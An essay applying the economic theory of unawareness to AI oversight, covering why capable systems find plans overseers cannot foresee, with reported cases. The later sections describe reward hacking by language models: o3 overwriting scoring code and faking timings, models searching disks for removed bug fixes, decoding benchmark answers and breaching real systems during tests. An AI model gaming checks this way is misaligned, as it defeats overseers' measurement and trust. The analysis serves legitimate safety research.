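# Overseeing AI systems whose options humans cannot foresee: what the theory of unawareness implies

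## What does it mean to be unaware of an option rather than unsure about it?

In economics and logic, a person is unaware of a possibility if they do not conceive of it at all, and uncertain about it if they conceive of it but do not know whether it holds. Computer scientists began to build formal models of unawareness in the 1980s, and economists soon followed, to study contracts, trade and games. The distinction matters for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) because a person who is unsure about an option can forbid it, test for it or put a price on it, but cannot do any of these by name if they have never thought of it.

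A woman buying a house has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can collect in cellars. She hires a surveyor who knows about it. She is uncertain about the roof and doubts it will last another ten years, so she asks him to look at it closely. She does not ask about radon because she is unaware of it, not because she has judged the risk to be small.

A chess player may fail to foresee something because her calculation is limited, not because she is unaware of it. She knows the rules, so she can conceive of every legal move her opponent might make, but she still loses to a combination eight moves deep because she could not work out where those moves led. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a survey of the field, distinguishes these two reasons why someone might not know a statement that is true in all circumstances. The person may not have drawn all the implications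 of what she knows, as when mathematicians have not yet proved a theorem, or she may lack one of the concepts in the statement. Logicians have not always kept the two apart. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced a logic in which a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. Halpern and Rêgo (2018) point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that "awareness" in such a logic can mean either familiarity with the terms of a statement or the ability to compute its truth within a given time. The two failures need different remedies, since more time to think helps the chess player but not the homeowner, who needs somebody to mention radon.

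Economists call the homeowner the principal and the surveyor the agent, the party that carries out the task. When the agent is an AI system, the principal is its overseer, the human or institution that assigns the task and answers for the result. An action is a single step the agent can take, such as sending a message or running a command, and a plan is a sequence of actions chosen for their combined effect.

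Whether an unforeseen plan is a case of unawareness depends on a common assumption in economic models, that a person who is aware of each elementary proposition is aware of every statement that can be built from them. If the same holds for actions and plans, an overseer who can conceive of every action can conceive of every plan, and she is surprised by a plan only because of her limited calculation, rather than unawareness. Schipper doubts the assumption because people often fail to connect thoughts that they hold separately. The doubt seems fair, since someone who has read a computer's list of commands has hardly thought of every program that can be written with them.

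### Unawareness and a probability of zero

Being unaware of radon is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* quotes a referee who reported a "folk wisdom" that unawareness is often just another name for such a belief, and who did not know whether this was right. A house buyer who gives radon a probability of zero has radon in mind. She can name it, bet against it at any odds, and write into her agreement with the surveyor that he need not test for it. She also gives a probability of one to the house being free of radon. A buyer who has never heard of the gas assigns no probability to either. In Schipper's model, the probability of an event that a person cannot express is undefined.

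Being unaware of an event can lead to different behaviour from being certain that it will not happen. Suppose that a firm may face a costly lawsuit, and that its buyer can choose among three otherwise identical contracts. Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit. Under contract 2, the seller bears it. Under contract 3, the seller also bears it, but the buyer pays him compensation if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 and avoids contract 3, under which she expects to pay for nothing. A buyer who is certain that there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and avoids contract 1. Only a buyer who does not have the lawsuit in mind can be indifferent among all three, because nobody can consistently assign probability zero to both an event and its negation. *Preference-Based Unawareness*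 (Schipper, 2011) generalises this pattern by characterising a person as unaware of an event exactly when neither the event nor its negation affects her choices.

A weakness of the test is that a buyer who reads contract 3 carefully learns from it that a lawsuit is possible. Schipper accepts that when the description of an option changes what a person is aware of, her choices reveal very little. He also shows that an outside analyst can reproduce an unaware person's choices with a probability measure that assigns zero to everything she is unaware of. That measure is the analyst's construction, and he argues that nobody could attribute it to her as a belief. The behavioural evidence for distinguishing unawareness from uncertainty is therefore weaker than the conceptual case.

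The difference is clearer when someone has to write a rule. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) describes a buyer who wants a quantum computer with one technical property rather than a rival one. If she is only unsure which property the machine has, she can sign an enforceable contract that makes the sale conditional on its having the right one. If she cannot express the difference between the two properties, she cannot write that contract. She could still refuse to buy until the seller explained the machine, provided she knew that he understood it fully. But if she does not know what he is aware of, she can infer nothing from his silence.

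Halpern and Piermont also find a partial solution. Their buyer may learn that all of a particular company's machines are the unwanted kind without learning what sets them apart. She can then demand the right to return any machine made by that company. The homeowner could similarly require the house to pass every test that the health authorities recommend. This rule would cover radon even though she had never heard of it, but it would miss any hazard that the authorities' list left out.

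### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a state space, a set S of states, each a complete description of a way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so "the house has radon" is the set of all states in which it does. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that event E has occurred, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. In the usual version, a person who does not know something always knows that she does not know it, a property that logicians call negative introspection. This property fits the roof example but not the radon example. When the economist Oliver Hart was planning his own house, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) remark in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that it would be absurd to say a person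 in that position knew that he did not know about the regulations.

Several economists had therefore hoped to capture unawareness by dropping negative introspection and keeping the rest of the model. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a variant of the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog in the night. There are three possible states: a human intruder came, a dog came, or nobody came. A human intruder would make the household's dog bark, and a strange dog would make the cat howl, so in either state Watson learns the truth. If nobody comes, both animals stay quiet, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks all three states are possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of a human intruder. But in the same model he is also aware that he is unaware of one, which is impossible without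 having a human intruder in mind.

Their theorem shows that the difficulty goes beyond this example. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the person is unaware of E. They ask for three properties:

- Plausibility: a person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that she does not know. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: a person never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅.
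- AU introspection: a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

They add to these necessitation, a property that knowledge has in nearly every model. It means that a person knows whatever is true in every state, so K(S) = S.

Now suppose that in some state the homeowner is unaware of radon. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness. Plausibility, applied to that unawareness as an event in its own right, implies that she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of radon. But by KU introspection she never knows that she is unaware of radon, which makes "she does not know that she is unaware of radon" true in every state. So there is something true in every state that she fails to know, and necessitation forbids this. The supposed state cannot exist. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, puts the whole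 proof on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Since E could be any event, the person is aware of everything. Weaker assumptions about knowledge do not help much. If one replaces necessitation with monotonicity, which says that a person who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, anyone unaware of a single event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try a much milder condition, that a person who is aware of radon at least knows that a house with radon is a house with radon. Under that condition, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

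One way to avoid this result is to reject an axiom. AU introspection is the most questionable, since the Watson model satisfies the other two. But without it, a person could contemplate her unawareness of radon without having radon in mind. Dekel and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the state space. In the standard model, a state is both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, but these descriptions must differ if hers leaves something out.

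### Richer and poorer state spaces

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004, final version 2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replaced the single state space with a family of spaces, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. Each state in a richer space specifies whether the roof is sound and whether the house has radon, while each state in a poorer space specifies only whether the roof is sound. A projection maps each richer state to a poorer one by removing whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The surveyor reasons with states from the richer space. The homeowner's unawareness consists in considering only states from the poorer space, where "the house has radon" is neither true nor false. The 1998 proof then fails near its end. "She does not know that she is unaware of radon" now holds only in states whose vocabulary includes radon, and she can know that it holds only if she is aware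 of radon. The argument therefore yields only the harmless conclusion that a person who is unaware of radon is unaware of radon.

All three axioms hold in this model, as do the usual properties of knowledge, including negative introspection for everything the person is aware of. The homeowner can therefore reason faultlessly about everything she conceives of and still be unaware of radon. Heifetz and colleagues mention an alternative by the economist Christian Ewerhart that keeps a standard structure. In his model, a person who is unaware of an event believes that it is false, so the homeowner would again have an opinion about radon.

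Because different people can reason on different rungs, the model can also represent asymmetric awareness, where one party conceives of possibilities that another does not. Each party may be aware of something the other is not, in which case the ladder has branches. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. In Schipper's figures, a share is worth $100, the lawsuit would subtract $20 and the innovation would add $20. The owner therefore thinks a share is worth $80 or $100 and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so a price of $100 can suit them both. Under the classic "no-trade" theorems, rational people with full awareness would not make such a purely speculative deal. The owner and the buyer can each also know that the other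 has overlooked something, but neither can know what they themselves have overlooked.

### Knowing that something is missing

A person can, however, suspect that there are possibilities they have not thought of. Awareness of unawareness means knowing that such possibilities exist without knowing what they are. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that he himself has not thought of, but he cannot name any of them, because he would then be aware of it. Their logic distinguishes "she knows that there is something of which she is unaware" from "there is something of which she knows that she is unaware". KU introspection excludes only the second.

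A person can have good reason to suspect that she is unaware of something. Grant and Quiggin argue that she may reach this suspicion by induction, from times when she later discovered what she had missed and from the gaps she can see in other people's awareness. A homeowner whose last house had a defect she had never heard of has reason to think that the next one may too. She may well pay for a surveyor for that reason alone, and game theorists can represent her suspicion as a placeholder move with a guessed payoff. But she cannot tell from her suspicion which test to ask for, and past surprises are a poor guide to how much the next one will cost.

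## Why might a more capable AI have options its overseers cannot anticipate?

A house buyer hires a surveyor partly because he may know of hazards that she has never heard of. An overseer who gives a task to a highly capable AI system is in a similar position. The system is useful because it can find solutions that she would miss, and for the same reason it may find some that she would have forbidden if she had thought of them. Several writers have argued that this gap widens as AI systems become more capable. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

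1. The real world allows more plans than people can search.
2. People know only some of the rules that determine what a plan will do.
3. A more capable system searches further than people do, and may know rules that they do not.
4. The system uses what it finds when that serves its objective.
5. Therefore, some of the plans that the system would choose lie outside what its overseers have considered.

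Some arithmetic makes the first premise plausible. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions at each of ten steps. It then has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible plans. If a billion people each checked one plan a second, they would need about 3,000 years to check them all. In practice, people use experience to discard most plans without looking at them, and they may discard a good plan this way.

The first premise mostly produces failures of calculation, like the chess player's, while the second produces unawareness, because an overseer who does not know that a physical effect exists cannot conceive of the actions that exploit it.

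The argument also assumes, without stating it, that some of the plans people have not considered are better, by the system's own objective, than the ones they have. If people already know the best way to do a job, a system that examines a million more plans will still choose that one. And even if the conclusion is true, an unforeseen plan need not be harmful, as when a mathematician asks an AI for a proof in the hope of getting one she would not have thought of.

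### From Vinge to rich domains

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. Vinge came to think that all writers who imagine such minds reach a point where extrapolation fails. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account.

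In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say with any precision what it can and cannot do. A modern chess program is uncontainable in chess for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but it is containable in the wider world, because he knows it will not knock the board over.

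An agent can surprise people without being more capable than they are. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still search a part of the space that they find hard to handle, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. The third premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be, since a system that searches in different places from people could have the same effect as one that searches further.

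He reserves the term "strong" uncontainability for agents that know facts people do not. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. But they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends partly on its surroundings. According to a companion entry, *Rich domain*, a domain is rich to the extent that it meets two conditions, which match the first two premises of the argument. The first is that there are too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to find all the best ones. The second is that people cannot easily use what they know about how the domain works to rule out an event or show that a goal is out of reach. In the entry's ranking, the narrowest domain is noughts and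 crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a purely logical game, followed by chess and go, also as logical games. A physical game of noughts and crosses is richer than all of these, and the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole are richer still.

A physical game of noughts and crosses can be richer than go because the players can do things that the rules do not mention. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, which include bribing the opponent, drugging him, switching the pieces while he looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. The entry proposes assigning a probability of at least one third to any given superintelligence being uncontainable, unless its options are hardly more complicated than reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. Nobody measured this figure, which serves only to make "almost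 all" definite enough to argue about.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect that some unforeseen plans will be unwelcome. He calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of his examples, a system whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. An objective usually captures only part of what an overseer wants, and the more plans a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that does very well on that part and badly on the rest.

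### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard illustration of why a better planner is hard to predict. If a novice could predict every move Deep Blue would make, he could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. He plays much worse, so he cannot predict them all, though he can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will beat him.

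These two beliefs are consistent, even though the moves determine the result. *Vingean uncertainty* explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the novice, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. Now suppose another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. On every turn, the novice has the same expectations about both players' moves, but he expects to do far better against RandomBlue.

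The difference lies in what he learns from a surprising move. If RandomBlue makes a move that he thought was poor, the move probably is poor, because it was chosen at random. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it is probably better than he thought. He cannot learn this from his beliefs about individual moves, and he lacks the computing power to work out the whole game from them. He predicts the result from a more general belief that Deep Blue chooses moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, and that it estimates this likelihood better than he does.

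This reasoning depends on a large gap in skill. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss it in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You will sometimes correctly spot a blunder by a player who is only moderately better than you. But if a move by Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, looks like a blunder, most people should doubt their own analysis. The stronger player need not be better at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess engine that mistook a drawn position for a win, although such engines easily beat any human.

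Some of this carries over to open settings. A person who could predict every step of a better planner could plan as well as it does, whether the task is chess or running a company, so a weaker planner working without help cannot predict every step. But a novice with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves and play as well as it does. An overseer with AI tools may therefore foresee much more than she could without them.

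The other half of the comparison, that the result is easy to predict, applies less well to AI systems. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, a visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. She can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, she has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there, and knows the city. Deep Blue's goal is known because the rules of chess define winning and its programmers built it to win. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an AI system with a complex training history is trying to achieve.

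Even if the overseer knows the objective, she may also care how the AI achieves it. Deep Blue's programmers care only that it wins the game, but the visitor also cares whether her friend runs red lights on the way to the airport. She can be confident that they will arrive without knowing whether he will run any. The better he is at getting there on time, the more ways he may know of doing it that she would not accept.

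The novice also has a complete list of the possible moves. He can give each of the 20 moves a probability of 5% because he can work them out from the rules of chess. An overseer in an open setting has no such list, so the sketch of the air conditioner is a better model of her position than the chessboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison for a much larger claim. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also part of the supplement, they argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its steps and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) reports that they distinguish "hard calls", such as which strategy an AI would use against humanity, from the "easy call" that it would win. But they also believe that such an AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict, so they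 cannot base this forecast on knowing its goal. They must also claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to take resources that people depend on. One can reject that claim and still accept that an AI will have options its overseers have not considered.

### Closed domains

In some domains people can list every option. In noughts and crosses, two players can fill the squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and many children learn how to force a draw. An opponent cannot beat a player who knows how to do this, however intelligent the opponent is. If engineers could confine an AI system to such a domain, the first two premises would be false and its overseers could check everything it might do.

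Yudkowsky replies that only the abstract game is closed. A real program runs on a physical computer, and he imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately absurd, though *Rich domain* cites an evolutionary algorithm for designing circuits that once made a radio out of transistors.

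A physical connection alone does not create an option, however. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody thinks moving the Moon is one of the thrower's options, because she cannot isolate and control the effect. Arbital uses this example and points out that it assumes the AI could not find a way to control the effect either. People make that judgement with the same incomplete knowledge that the second premise describes.

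The objection therefore holds for simple programs in simple settings, and it suggests a way to design safer systems. Some researchers have proposed restricting an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, so severely that its domain becomes narrow. But the tasks for which people most want a highly capable AI, such as running a business or doing scientific research, are hard to do within a closed domain.

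### Physical limits and chaos

Another objection is that the world itself limits what any intelligence can do. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this objection on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If a system can't be predicted reliably, nobody can make detailed plans that depend on what it will do, and extra intelligence helps less.

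The research group AI Impacts calculates how far ahead anyone can predict a pinball's path. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. No player, however intelligent, can plan further than this. Better measurement helps very little, because predicting one more bounce requires measuring the starting position five times more precisely.

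Heninger and Johnson suspect that human brains are also partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate than some writers fear. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, and conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Another page by Heninger and Johnson's group, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), calls this conclusion unlikely because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson likewise accept that AI could far surpass people at many tasks.

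*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that if the unpredictability of the world prevented effective planning, people could not plan effectively either. A more capable system would have little left to discover only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that are useful for planning, and nobody has shown that they have. A planner can also control a chaotic system rather than predict it. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A planner can also avoid chaotic systems altogether, as a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out.

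This reply seems right for the present argument, which requires only that an AI search further than its overseers. Chaos limits how far both can search. If anything, chaos is a stronger objection to the claim that a superior planner's success is easy to predict, because even the planner may be unable to predict the outcome of a plan that depends on a chaotic system.

Physical limits give overseers one advantage. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* observes that the laws of physics constrain a superintelligence too, and that it is unlikely to overturn known laws. An overseer can therefore rule out whole classes of plans without listing them, such as any plan that needs a perpetual-motion machine. But the plans that worry overseers most, such as misleading a customer or breaking into a computer, violate no law of physics.

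### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to equating capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can keep control of a very capable system by limiting the power it acquires. Chess supports the distinction, since a weak player can beat a much stronger one who starts with few enough pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe skill in terms of how many pieces a player can give up and still win.

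Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a related criticism, that markets, societies and ecosystems would respond to anything an AI did, so it could not simply treat the world as a problem to solve on its own. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make another, that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

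Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system can turn capability into power by persuading people, acquiring money or breaking into computers. AI Frontiers reports one of their examples, a language model with an account on the social network X that came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for funds. The example supports both sides, because the model gained resources that few people would have expected, but it got them because people gave it an account and sent it donations.

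The objection is more about how much damage an unforeseen plan could do than about whether there will be one. A system that can only send emails can still choose from a vast number of them, and its overseer will not have thought of them all. But limiting the system's power removes options, including ones she has never thought of. If the system cannot access the company's bank account, no plan that requires access will work, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This protection fails if the system can get to the money by a route she does not know about.

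### Safeguards in the objective

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that designers can prevent obvious harms by adding simple terms to a system's objective. He made the point in a 2019 public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had described a robot that disables a human so that she cannot switch it off before it fetches the coffee. LeCun thought only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without such safeguards.

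His proposal is better than it may first appear, because a safeguard can refer to an outcome rather than a method. If the designer can name a harm, such as injuring someone, she can attach a large penalty that covers every way of causing it, including ways that nobody has imagined. This would guard against many of the crude disasters in the literature, including Bostrom's paralysed faces.

LeCun's argument holds for obvious harms, but it does not deal with harms that the designer fails to name, which are the concern of this section. Suppose that a company asks an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints and adds penalties for lying to customers and for deleting what they write. The system moves the complaints form to a page that hardly anyone can find, without lying or deleting anything. The company could add a penalty for this too, but only after somebody has thought of it.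 Each new penalty is also another criterion that the system could satisfy in an unintended way, since a penalty for injuries will in practice be a penalty for the injuries that the system detects or that people report.

### What is empirical, and what "could not foresee" means

The premises differ in how much evidence they need. The number of possible plans can be calculated, but whether people's shortcuts already lead them to the best plans has to be tested, and the answer will vary by task. The history of science supports the premise that people know only some of the rules, since every generation has found effects that earlier ones did not suspect. It is well established that more capable systems search further in chess, but this premise has to be tested separately for each kind of system and work.

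The fourth premise, that the system will use what it finds, depends most on how developers build and train it. A system could discover an unexpected plan and not carry it out because it was trained to prefer familiar methods or to ask first. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory with no testable predictions about present systems. Whether or not that is true of their book, the narrower argument here can be tested on present systems. If it is right, AI systems that search widely should sometimes achieve their objectives by means their developers did not expect.

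It is easy to read too much into such examples, because humans' failure to foresee a plan does not show that they could not have foreseen it. Bostrom's smiling faces make sense to anyone who hears about them, so a designer who overlooked that plan could have found it with an hour's thought or a more suspicious colleague. Finding other plans might require a specialist, or a team with AI tools. The air conditioner is the hardest of these to foresee, since people in the 11th century would have missed it even with the sketch in front of them, though they might have understood it if somebody had explained the physics.

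A record of what people expected and what the system did is enough to show that they did not foresee its plan. Showing that they could not have foreseen it is harder, because that claim covers every effort they might have made. The best evidence would be a case in which able people with good tools searched hard for such plans in advance and still missed the one the system used.

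## Have AI systems found options that their developers did not foresee?

AI systems have surprised their developers for decades, but a surprise does not show that the developers were unaware of the option. They may have thought of it and wrongly believed that the system could not use it, or known about it and paid it no attention. The recorded cases fall into three groups:

- Unimagined: as far as anyone can tell, nobody had thought of the option.
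- Believed unavailable: people had thought of the option, or of its result, but believed it was impossible or blocked.
- Neglected: people in the field knew of the option but ignored it or thought it was poor.

### Early cases

Many of the older stories come from evolutionary algorithms, which generate random variants of a design, keep those that score best and vary them again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who use these algorithms.

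In one, a team at the University of Freiburg used such an algorithm to get as many points as possible in the Atari game Q\*bert. It found two bugs. The first, which other people already knew about, let the player bait an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and score for the kill without losing a life. The second appeared when the player finished the first level in a particular sequence. The game then did not advance to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score rose rapidly to close to a million. The previous best was around 24,000. Developers of the original game had not heard of this bug despite decades of play, though they had worked on a different version.

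Another team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot spent on the ground, including one in which no foot ever touched it. The team thought that walking this way was impossible, but the algorithm found a gait. In the video, they saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

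The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, it did so perfectly. He then disabled the components that weren't connected to the main circuit, which should have made no difference, but the circuit performed worse. It depended on electromagnetic coupling between parts that weren't wired together, and on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Lehman and colleagues think a human designer would not have considered this and probably would not have known how to use it. The circuit is the nearest real counterpart to the air conditioner sketch.

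Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, has produced similar surprises. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders when all of them were out of sight and the seekers when any hider was visible. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers thought locking the ramps would be the last stage.

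After 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the fort. This worked because agents could propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could move the box too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, and was not surprised by the use of ramps, but had not expected this "box surfing". OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. In the team's statistics on how agents used objects, box surfing showed up only as a slight increase in box movement.

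The most famous surprise is of a different kind, because it was a legal move to a point that everyone watching could see was empty. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said it went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. Humans make such discoveries too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it.

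### Reward hacking by language models

Developers now train language models partly on programming tasks, using automatic tests to decide whether the model earns a reward. A model is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score without doing the intended task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases from the organisation's evaluations of what AI systems can do unaided. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on.

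In one task, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3's program found that answer in memory and returned it. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave full marks. METR noticed some of these cases because the scores were implausibly high, and then read every run on the same tasks. On tasks where scores could not exceed 1, it had another AI model search the transcripts for signs of cheating.

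o3 seems to have known that METR would object. After it had produced its plan for the graphics chip, METR asked ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat did little good either. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. This is direct evidence for the premise that a system will use what it finds, at least for o3 on this task. METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way, although it paid people for high scores. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such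 as starting the clock late.

Many coding tests contain another route to a high score. Their designers take an open-source project, return it to its state before somebody fixed a bug, and ask the model to fix the bug. But the software that records a project's history keeps later versions unless someone deliberately removes them, so the copy may still contain the real fix. Users reported in 2025 that models were reading these fixes. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix.

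Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed this route and tested whether models would still look for it. He removed the later history, blocked the network and let the models only read files. Eight models then attempted 20 tasks from three large projects, three times each. Nearly all the models searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history first, then its raw storage and the rest of the disk. One model reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark test and that the fix might still be there.

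Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately, and it did almost none of this. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's figure for the same model makes this doubtful. One possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 uses an answer that is readily available but does not search for one that someone has removed.

Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, sometimes worked out which test it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. When Anthropic, its developer, analysed the runs, it found two successful attempts and sixteen failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Partner to Address Security Incident During Model Evaluation*, and Anthropic in *Investigating Three Real-World Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations*, that their agents had reached real organisations' systems during tests. Rogero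 cites both reports and adds that OpenAI's models had also got into some of the company's internal systems during training.

### Three scores for one model

Unforeseen routes can make it impossible to say how capable a system is. METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such runs:

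| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The spread comes from different ways of counting runs in which the model cheats. Suppose that Sol attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing twice and getting full marks by cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% (two out of four) if METR leaves out the six cheating runs. The horizon would therefore be below, above or right at 20 hours, respectively.

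If the designers had closed every route to a high score except doing the task, the six cheating runs would have scored nothing instead of full marks. METR counts behaviour as cheating only if it improves the model's performance by exploiting a bug or using a strategy that the task disallows. The large gap between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore means that the designers left other routes to a high score open on tasks that matter to the estimate.

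The size of the gap is little evidence of how many routes there were, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks when it left out the cheating runs, so a few tasks can change the result a lot. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest of these tasks at about a day of human work. The designers had also foreseen some of the routes, since they disallowed them in the instructions.

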